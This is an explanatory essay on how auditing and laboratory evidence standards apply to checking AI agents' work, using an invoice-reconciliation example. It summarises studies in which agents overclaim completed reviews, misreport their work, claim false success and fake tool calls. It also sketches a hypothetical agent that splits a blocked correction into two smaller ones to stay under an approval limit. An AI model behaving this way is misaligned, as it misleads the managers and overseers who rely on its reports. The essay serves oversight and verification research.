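# Standards of evidence from auditing, laboratories and engineering, applied to the work of AI agents

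## Checking delegated work: the people, the records and the agent

Anyone who relies on work done by someone else needs a way to know that it was done, and done correctly. Auditors, laboratories, software teams, engineering firms, aircraft mechanics, finance departments and courts all depend on delegated work, and they have written rules for what the worker must record, who must check it and what counts as proof.

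Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and then report what they did. Most of the old rules assume a human worker whom a manager can question and an employer can dismiss. Some rules depend heavily on that assumption and others hardly at all, so each rule has to be examined separately to see whether it still protects anyone when the worker is a program.

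### What happens in an agent run

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, with limited supervision. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A tool is a function such as "look up this purchase order" or "send this email". The model only produces text. When it writes a request for a tool, the scaffolding runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input.

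*Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the sequence of a run. A person gives the agent a command or discusses the task with it. The agent then plans, calls a tool, reads the result to check its progress, and chooses the next call. It repeats this loop and may pause for a human at a checkpoint or when it hits an obstacle. The run ends when the agent treats the task as complete, sometimes wrongly, or when it reaches a limit that the developers set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

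Anthropic uses the word "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the path in advance. A checker can read such a program and know which steps it takes for every invoice it processes. An agent picks its steps as it goes, and may pick different ones when it gets the same task again, so the checker has to look at what happened in the particular run. Even a short run can involve many steps. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Tracing* describes a recorded run that lasted 97 seconds and included three agents (a main agent and two helpers it had started), 11 model responses and 10 tool calls.

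### Five hundred invoices, and one of them

A company might tell an agent to check 500 supplier invoices against purchase orders, correct mismatches in the ledger and report what it did. A purchase order records what the buyer agreed to buy and at what price. The ledger contains the company's accounts, including what it owes each supplier.

Accounts clerks have long done this matching by hand. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2003) lets federal agencies pay a single invoice under $2,500 as soon as they have matched the contract, the invoice and the documents that show receipt and acceptance. The receipt documents must include the vendor's name, the contract number and a description of the goods or services, according to FindLaw's copy of the federal payment rules.

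Checking invoices is a realistic job for an agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, includes a task in which the finished agent checks 60 supplier invoices against what the parties agreed and flags the ones a person should look at. The share of faulty invoices that the agent flags counts for 30% of the score, because missing one is the costly error in accounts payable. Another 20% depends on whether the agent's reasons include enough detail, such as amounts and line references, for a reviewer to act on them.

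The company ordered 40 boxes from a paper supplier at $18 each, or $720. On invoice 217, the supplier billed them at $21 each, or $840, and a clerk entered $840 in the ledger as the amount owed. The agent found the difference and changed the ledger entry to $720.

| What remains | Sample for invoice 217 | Who writes it | Who could alter it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed state of the world | Ledger, amount owed on invoice 217: $720.00 | The accounting system, on the agent's instruction | Anyone with permission to edit the ledger, the agent included |
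| Trace | 10:42:05, look up order 3382; result: 40 boxes at $18.00. 10:42:09, set invoice 217 to $720.00; result: success | The scaffolding writes the tool calls and results; the agent composes the messages between them | Whoever runs the scaffolding, and the agent too if its tools reach the trace's storage |
| Independent record | Accounting database's change log: 10:42:09, account agent-04, invoice 217, old value 840.00, new value 720.00 | The database, automatically | The database's administrators |
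| Report | "Invoice 217: the unit price did not match the purchase order. I corrected the ledger to $720.00." | The agent | The agent until it sends the report, then anyone who can edit the stored copy |

The changed state is what the company wanted. NIST calls it "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "outcome". In its example, an agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. But the external state is seriously incomplete as evidence of what the agent did. If an invoice agrees with its purchase order, the ledger looks the same whether the agent checked that invoice or skipped it, so a checker has to turn to records of the run.

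The *trace* is the step-by-step record of a run, made up of messages, tool calls and tool results. The scaffolding records each tool call as it happens, while the agent writes its own plans and summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) relies on this difference to compare what coding agents wrote about their work with the tool calls they had made. The evidence that an agent checked order 3382 is therefore the recorded entry for the look-up. A message in the middle of the trace that reads "I have now checked order 3382" is no better evidence than the same sentence in the final report.

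*Log* is a broader term, which NIST defines as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". The scaffolding keeps one such log, the tool-call entries in a trace. Databases, mail servers and door locks keep others.

Some of those make an *independent record*, meaning a record of the same event by a system or person the agent does not control. If the agent claims to have emailed the paper supplier, the mail gateway's delivery log is an independent record. A record's independence depends on the agent's permissions, which can change. If someone gives the agent an administrator's password to the accounting database, the change log in the table is no longer independent, even though it looks the same as before.

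The *report* is the agent's own account of what it did and found, usually written at the end. Readers tend to see it first. On OpenAI's platform, the software assembles a trace only after the agent's turn ends, so the answer can appear before there is a trace to compare it with.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks records on four levels by how hard they are to alter. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a sign. In an append-only record, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained record, mathematical fingerprints link each entry to the next, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it. Signed records are the highest level, and an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them. One tool the paper describes checks each tool call against company policy before it runs and writes a signed,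 chained record of it, adding a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. According to the paper, few agent systems have such protections. Even a signed record won't show an action that was never recorded.

### Relying on work nobody watched

The finance manager who receives the report did not see the agent open invoice 217. Redoing the whole job would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Like anyone who relies on other people's work, such as a shareholder or an airline passenger, she can check some of it and has to accept the rest on evidence.

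Reading the entire trace is not a very practical check. An agent that looks up each invoice and each purchase order separately makes 1,000 tool calls before it corrects anything. Coding agents usually leave shorter traces. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 65 tool calls, excluding sessions with none, but developers tend not to read through even traces of that length. The two researchers cite interviews with seventeen developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb to oversee agents. They also cite user studies in which people found it cumbersome to verify work against plain traces, and an interface meant to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

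The manager's main evidence is therefore the agent's report on its own work. Human workers report on their own work too. But research on trust in automation, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, assumed that a designer had decided what the operator would see, such as a gauge, a warning light or a log. An agent's summary comes from the same process that did the work, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents agents misreporting what they did.

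Agents are not yet good enough at bookkeeping for her to accept the report without checking it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% against expert-written grading rubrics. No model scored above 2.6% on a stricter measure, which credits a model with a task only if it succeeds in all eight attempts. Matching an invoice to an order is probably easier than most of those tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to how many of the 500 the agent would get wrong, but they are reason enough to check.

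### What people built, and against what

People met this difficulty long before there was software. Their answers differ because they had different dangers in mind: fraud, error, forgetting and dispute.

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts for the benefit of people who have money in the company but do not run it. Managers may have misstated the figures, either to make the company look better or by mistake, so the auditor checks a selection of entries against documents, preferably ones from outside the company.

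Laboratory researchers write down procedures and readings as they work, with dates and often a witness's signature, mainly because they would otherwise forget them. A dated notebook page could also help settle a patent dispute by showing who invented something first, since US law favoured the first inventor until 2013.

Software teams use code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it joins the shared program, mainly to catch errors. Engineers who alter the design of a bridge or an engine record what they changed, why, and who approved it. This change record mainly guards against forgetting, since whoever maintains the bridge in twenty years will have few of the designers left to ask.

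In aircraft maintenance, the mechanic signs for the work. For certain tasks where a mistake could endanger the aircraft, a second qualified person also inspects it. The danger is an error that nobody can see once the panel is closed.

Internal control is the set of rules a company imposes on its own staff. For example, one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays, so a thief would need an accomplice. Matching invoices to purchase orders is another internal control, and it catches honest mistakes as well as fraud.

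The law of evidence deals with disputes that have already begun, in which each side has reason to slant its account. Common-law courts prefer witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine. They are wary of second-hand statements but make an exception for records that a business keeps routinely.

The concepts of error and forgetting apply easily to agents. Forgetting is, if anything, a bigger problem for them, because an agent generally keeps nothing from a finished run except what the scaffolding saved. Fraud is harder to carry over, because some rules against it rely on deterrence, which only works on someone with something to lose. Other rules don't depend on intent. For example, stopping one party from both making and approving a payment guards against false entries whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

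### Did it do the work, did it do it correctly, and who answers for it?

These questions call for different evidence, though people often ask them as if they were one. The manager has strong evidence about whether the agent changed the ledger for invoice 217, because the ledger, the trace and the database's change log agree, and the agent could not write to the change log.

Now suppose the warehouse's receiving note lists 36 boxes, while the order and the invoice both list 40. At $18 a box, the company owes $648, so the agent's figure of $720 is wrong even though every record of the correction is genuine. The manager needed a record of the delivery to find the mistake, and ten more records of the same edit would not have helped.

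Doing a job correctly also means following the rules, and the record may not show whether the agent did. Suppose the company requires a controller's approval for any correction above $100, which includes this one for $120. Nian and colleagues show that if a record has no field for approvals, the rule becomes undecidable, meaning nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the record contains.

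Who is responsible for the $72 error is a separate question. The agent followed the company's instruction to check invoices against purchase orders, and nobody mentioned the warehouse. Responsibility might lie with the manager who wrote the instruction, the firm that supplies the agent, or a controller who approved the change. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user through the agent to the tools and services it calls, and find that current records tend to capture the last link better than the earlier ones. The change log for invoice 217 lists an account, agent-04, but no person.

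## How often agents' reports differ from what they did

When an agent writes "I checked all 500 invoices", the finance manager can't tell from that sentence alone whether it is true. Researchers have compared claims like this with traces, databases and program code, and found several kinds of error. A checker needs different information to catch each kind.

Suppose the agent looked up only 430 of the 500 invoices. "I checked all 500" is then a *false claim*, because the trace contradicts it. "I corrected 12 mismatches" may be accurate, but if the report leaves out the 70 skipped invoices, it contains an *omission*, because most readers would assume a full check. An *unsupported claim* goes further than the evidence. "The ledger now shows what we owe" is unsupported if the agent compared invoices only with purchase orders and not with the warehouse's receiving notes, though the statement could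 still be true.

The manager can detect the false claim by comparing it with the trace. She can notice the omission only if she knows how many invoices there were. She also has to know what else the company's debts depend on before she can question the unsupported claim.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, a test suite with five tasks fairly similar to the invoice job. In each task, an agent is asked to go through between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a check of mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

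Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in the context window of every proprietary model (the amount of text it can take in at once), so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room. The agents were also asked to report how they had scoped the review.

A program counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results included at least one line that appeared in no other file. This test is lenient, since an agent could pass it for an invoice by reading only the invoice number. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

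| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files out, claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |
| Left files out, did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files out, admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |

The researchers call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in misleading reports, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Of all 1,140 runs, 622 (55%) were incomplete and ended in a misleading report.

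Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their readers knew that someone had to look again. Finding a defect depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others.

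An agent that touches a file has not necessarily checked it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Some agents read a defect and still did not report it. When researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof, and said they had checked the argument line by line. An agent that knows what a normal invoice looks like could conceivably describe an abnormal one as normal and approve it.

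The 67.9% comes from a program that measured which files the agents touched. The 80.4% and the 55% depend on the judgement of a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which assessed the wording of the reports. The researchers chose large, deeply nested collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews, and the researchers warn against extending them to all agent work.

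In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required the agent to share the work with helper agents or forbade it. With helpers, agents produced fewer incomplete reviews (195 out of 600, down from 342), but a larger share of those were misleading (93.8%, up from 80.7%). Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. A manager who splits up the invoices would probably get more of them checked, but when some were missed, the agent would be no more likely to say so.

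### Reports from ordinary coding work

Developers see many kinds of misstatement that counting files would miss. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share their logs. They compared the reports' claims with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond what the records established. Of those reports, 100 contained two or more.

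The researchers do not present 37.24% as the rate for coding agents in general, or even for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session from public projects whose developers adopted logging early. They also left some claims undecided for lack of evidence but kept those reports in the total, which tends to make the figure too low.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

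- *Overstated task success* (69.3%). An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change that the developer was waiting for had not arrived.
- *Misreported observations* (13.3%). An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14. It had added four, which made ten.
- *Faulty technical explanations* (12.4%). An agent blamed one audio component for a program's silence, although no test had isolated that component as the cause.
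- *Misattributed evidence* (8.3%). An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy test result belonged to the previous version.

Most of these agents had done real work. The 225 tests passed, and the upload happened. A checker who confirmed only that the agent had done some work would have accepted the report. In the invoice job, the agent might correct invoice 217 only in a test copy of the ledger, then report the ledger as fixed, with a real tool call as evidence.

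Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time (median 5.6). The time excludes pauses before the developer's next message, so it is a poor measure of human effort. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures cover only errors that someone noticed, and the effects of the rest are unknown.

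Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by the four categories, to compare each claim in a report with the trace. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model a one-sentence prompt to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the one-sentence prompt scored 80.42%.

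Those are strong results, but FaithDetector's designers produced the answer key themselves, and they acknowledge that both may contain the same mistakes. The detector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a file. FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the researchers accepted that a successful installation normally creates it.

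### Confident endings

A customer-service agent may, for example, tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. Advani analysed 9,876 runs of a simulated customer-service test in which a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success at the end of 616 of them (36% of failed runs and about 6% of all runs).

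Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed such checks, and it had only 15 false successes.

In a second test, coding agents on personal apps claimed success at the end of 75.8% of the failed runs that had an explicit verdict. This figure comes from GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and excludes agent designs that always report success when they finish.

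Companies often ask another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several kinds of instructions and measured how well they ranked false successes as more suspicious than real ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification did not help.

The judges' verdicts varied with the wording of the runs' endings. Three judges rated runs that ended in confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended in an admission, whatever the agent had done. Advani also had a model rewrite the final messages of honest failures in a confident style, leaving the tool calls unchanged. After the rewriting, two judges each reversed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

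All five judges are now old models. The results for GPT-6 Astra in the coding study suggest that newer models do better, although it still missed 40% of the unfaithful claims when given only a simple request. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because it received a list of the untouched files and only had to determine what the report claimed about them.

A human checker's verdict also needs a supporting record. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten announced code fixes on a platform they run for AI agents. Their check did not confirm four of the fixes at the announced location. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in one it was in a different directory. In the fourth, the code was present after all, and the researchers could not reconstruct why their check had failed it.

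Ten claims from a single platform are weak evidence, and they may not be an agent's claims, because a human author operates the account that announced the fixes. The paper does show that such claims can be checked with little effort, since most of the work was searching named files for named pieces of code.

### What the developers publish

AI developers have begun to test for the problem themselves and publish results in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany a new model. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the company asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

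In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 left files out in 53 of 100 runs and gave a misleading report in 40 of those. The gap is most likely due to the different tasks. Anthropic's test gives the model a session that already contains the failures, while an OverclaimBench agent has to keep track of what it hasn't done during a long job of its own. The invoice job is more like the OverclaimBench task, so the 4.6% should give a manager little reassurance.

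Other statements in the cards are harder to turn into a rate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. It also notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, which is a different failing from misreporting its own work unprompted.

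### Why 80% and 37% do not compare

The 80.4% from OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews, while the 37.24% from the coding study by Yang and colleagues is a share of all sampled reports. As a share of all runs, the OverclaimBench figure is 55%, but the two studies still count different things. OverclaimBench counts only failures to be open about the files the agent left out, including reports that simply don't mention them. Yang and colleagues counted false or unsupported statements of any kind about the work, but not omissions.

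The tasks also differ. Researchers chose one set to require long, demanding reviews, while the other set was whatever work developers happened to need. The share of OverclaimBench runs with an explicit false claim, 35.9%, is close to 37.24% only by coincidence. The manager can't get an error rate for her 500 invoices from any of these figures, and she would learn more by checking a sample of her own agent's work.

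### Why the measures leave out intent

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reduce the comparison to two yes-or-no judgements. One is whether the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as instructed. The other is whether the report claims or strongly implies that it did. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a report is unfaithful when

completion according to the trace < completion according to the report.

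An agent that could not open a file and used another source is faithful under this definition, as long as it discloses the switch. The definition does not depend on what the agent wanted or believed. The other studies also compare statements with records or outcomes, which is an advantage because nobody has a reliable way to establish what an agent intended.

The behaviour may not involve any plan to deceive. OverclaimBench suggests that training may have rewarded convincing summaries because graders could not tell them from finished work. Another possibility is that training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned to separate doing the work from claiming it. OverclaimBench tested neither explanation. Under both, the manager would make the same mistake if she relied on the sentence about 500 invoices.

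A more practical weakness is that measures of this kind usually assume the trace is true. OverclaimBench cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. If an agent can fake looking up an invoice, the manager needs an independent record, such as the accounting system's access log.

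## When evidence is enough and of the right kind

Auditors rely on records that other people made, and they have agreed terms for judging whether those records are good enough. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB wrote the standard for company accounts, but most of its concepts also apply when a finance manager has to decide whether an agent really checked 500 invoices.

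### More evidence and better evidence

*Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence, and *appropriateness* is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. However, more evidence does not make up for poor quality.

Suppose the manager asks the agent ten times whether it checked invoice 217, and it confidently says yes each time. She knows little more than she did after the first answer, because all ten come from the same source. A single entry for order 3382 in the purchasing system's access log would be stronger evidence. Under a similar PCAOB rule, answers from a company's staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

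According to AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), the Australian version of the international standard, asking questions may turn up an error but ordinarily can't establish that there are none. The manager can therefore act on an agent's report that it skipped 70 invoices, but she needs other evidence before accepting a report that it skipped none.

Relevance depends on what a test examines, when, and in how much detail. An access log that shows the agent opened the purchasing system, but not which order it read, is not detailed enough to establish that it checked invoice 217. CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported* quotes PCAOB staff guidance that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable. If the manager wants to know why the agent accepted an odd invoice, the agent's own explanation is the most relevant evidence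 she has, but it is probably also the least reliable.

### Which sources auditors trust more

The PCAOB's ranking consists of four comparisons, and each has a fairly practical reason behind it.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Reason | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | Sources inside the company only | The company can't edit an outsider's files, and the outsider has less reason to favour its figures | The supplier's statement of what it is owed, rather than the ledger |
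| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | Controls limit who can change the data and help to catch mistakes | A change log that the agent can't edit, rather than a spreadsheet that it can |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | Anyone in between can drop or alter something | The manager opens order 3382 herself, rather than reading the agent's description of it |
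| Original documents | Copies and converted files | Conversion can lose or change content | The supplier's original invoice, rather than text the agent extracted from it |

These generalisations have exceptions. The AUASB points out that an independent outsider who doesn't know the facts is a poor source. For example, a supplier's new clerk might confirm the $840 for invoice 217 without knowing what the two companies had agreed.

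The Australian standard also ranks written evidence above spoken evidence. For example, it ranks a record written during a meeting above a participant's later spoken account of it. This ranking needs care with agents because everything they produce is written. As evidence, an agent's final report is closer to the participant's later account than to the record made during the meeting.

When two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do enough further work to resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. If the trace records "success" for the correction of invoice 217 but the ledger still shows $840, the manager should fix the entry and then check how many other "success" messages were wrong.

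### Assertions and the direction of a test

An *assertion* is a specific claim that managers make, openly or by implication, when they present a company's accounts. The PCAOB lists five kinds. For the $720 that the ledger shows for invoice 217, they are:

- *Existence or occurrence*: the purchase took place and the debt exists.
- *Completeness*: the ledger includes every such debt, as well as this one.
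- *Valuation or allocation*: $720 is the right amount.
- *Rights and obligations*: this company owes the money, rather than a sister company.
- *Presentation and disclosure*: the debt appears under the right heading.

Evidence for one assertion can't replace evidence for another. The trace and the change log proved that the agent had corrected invoice 217, but only the warehouse's receiving note showed that $720 was the wrong amount.

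To test occurrence or completeness, the auditor also has to start from the right records. Suppose a company receives 500 invoices, its clerks enter 498 of them in the ledger, and somebody adds an invented entry. To test occurrence, the auditor works from the ledger back to the invoices and finds the entry with no invoice behind it. This test cannot reveal the two unentered invoices, because they have no ledger entries to start from. To test completeness, the auditor works from the invoices to the ledger, which reveals the two gaps but not the invented entry.

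The AUASB gives the example of debts to suppliers. Testing the recorded debts may show that a company has overstated what it owes, but is irrelevant when checking for understatement. For that, the auditor looks at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records that match no invoice.

The manager can test the agent's work in the same two directions. To test occurrence, she takes each correction in the trace and looks for it in the database's change log. To test completeness, she takes each change that the database recorded for account agent-04 and looks for it in the trace. If the change log contains 13 corrections and the trace contains 12, the agent made one that its trace doesn't show.

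Completeness is the assertion the manager cannot verify from the agent's own log. Reading the 12 entries, however carefully, will not show her whether a thirteenth is missing. "I checked all 500 invoices" has the same weakness if the agent compiled the list itself. A faulty search might return only 480 files, and the trace would then show 480 checks out of 480. She needs a count from another source, such as the mailroom's register of incoming invoices.

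The log alone does not prove that the recorded action happened either, since METR found faked tool calls in agent transcripts. But a false entry at least gives the manager a time and an order number to look up.

### What an agent's record has to contain

Nian and colleagues turn these concerns into five properties of an agent's record. *Action recoverability* means someone can reconstruct what the agent did from the record. *Lifecycle coverage* means the record includes stages such as approvals, retries and handovers. *Policy checkability* means it contains the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule. *Responsibility attribution* means it identifies who was behind each action. *Evidence integrity* means it is protected against later changes.

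Two numbers measure action recoverability. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields recorded for those actions. Suppose a reviewer needs five fields for every look-up: the tool, the time, the document number, the quantity and the price. If the log includes all 1,000 look-ups but gives only the name of the tool, coverage is 1 and fidelity is 1/5. The reviewer would know that the agent made 1,000 look-ups, but not whether it compared any prices.

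Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent tries something more than once. Suppose the accounting system blocks the $120 correction to invoice 217 because it exceeds the $100 approval limit, and the agent makes two $60 corrections instead. A record of only the successful edits would show two ordinary corrections and omit the blocked attempt.

A company cannot repair a weak record afterwards. A signature added to a log in April is no evidence that nobody altered the log in March. Later analysis also cannot recover information that was never recorded and left no other trace.

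### Claims that someone can check

The chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends this framework from single actions to claims about many actions. Its example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

A claim is *auditable* under Zhao's definition when four elements are fixed before the check:

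- *The policy and its version.* Version 3 of policy P-7 covers external emails with attachments. Each must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.
- *The actions and period.* The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026.
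- *The records and their writers.* The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. The checker must be able to obtain all three.
- *The decision rule.* The firm and the checker agree in advance which findings lead to which verdict.

Zhao adapts these elements from the conditions auditors set before accepting an assignment, namely suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. The elements make the claim narrower than the firm's original sentence. It no longer covers emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, and this is clear without checking any logs.

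The checker can reach three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a grant for an email, this verdict also requires a grant log with no gaps for the time in question. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and all of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*, and the checker names the missing record.

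### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao assesses the March claim in five states, A to E. In state A, the checker has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. The claim is undecidable because a configuration contains no record of emails sent.

State B concerns an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and attachment hash in both logs match the agent's own entry. This email followed the policy, but the checker still has to match the records for every other email sent in March.

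In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains no grant, only a confirmation that a user apparently gave in the chat window. The gateway shows the delivery, and the server's complete log contains no grant that covers it, so this one email contradicts the March claim. AIMS, a draft technical standard for agents' identities and permissions, specifies that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The log entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under somebody's account.

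In state D, the agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable. The surviving records show no grant, but one may have existed, so the checker would be wrong to report a violation. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

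In State E, the signatures and hash chain in the agent's log all verify. The log contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the entry may have dropped out of the log, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, but the verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

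### The proofs and their assumptions

Zhao argues that agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice, and proves that no claim of this kind can count as supported without them. The proofs rest on a simplified model:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave an action out of their records, but they never record one that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. The agent and its team can't alter or forge those records.
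- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind for the period.

A *world* is any history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let R(w) be the records the rule uses in world w. Suppose R(w₁) = R(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The rule gets the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

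Each of the conditions follows from constructing such a pair of worlds.

To confirm that the agent made no improper ledger corrections, the manager needs an independent record that would show any it made, such as the change log. Suppose the agent made 12 proper corrections and logged them all. If it had also made an improper thirteenth and left it out, its own log would be the same. No sound rule that reads only the agent's log can therefore return "supported".

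To show that an action was authorized, a record may need to tie the approval to the action's arguments, which are the values that determine what a tool call does, such as a recipient or an amount. Suppose the company requires a controller to approve the amount of each correction, but the independent record shows only that she approved a change to invoice 217. The record would be the same whether she approved $720 or $648, so it can't support the claim that she approved every amount.

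Signatures and hashes can't show that a log is complete, because they still verify when an action was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which an agent's scaffolding kept a log about itself, with a hash chain over the entries. The hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the scaffolding flagged all 28.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The policy requires a grant for every email, so a single email with no matching grant in a complete grant log is enough.

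METR's findings make it hard to accept the assumption that agents never record invented actions. The three impossibility results hold without it, since allowing fabrication only adds more possible worlds. The contradiction in state C depends more on it. The gateway shows that an email left the firm, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes partly from the agent's own entry. If that entry could be false, someone else might have used the account, and the checker would be in the same position as in state E. To rule that out, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

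The assumption about approvals could also fail. An agent that can use the controller's signed-in session could approve its own corrections, and the authorization server would record the approvals under her name. Even if every assumption is true, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent might find a route around the gateway.

### What Article 12 leaves open

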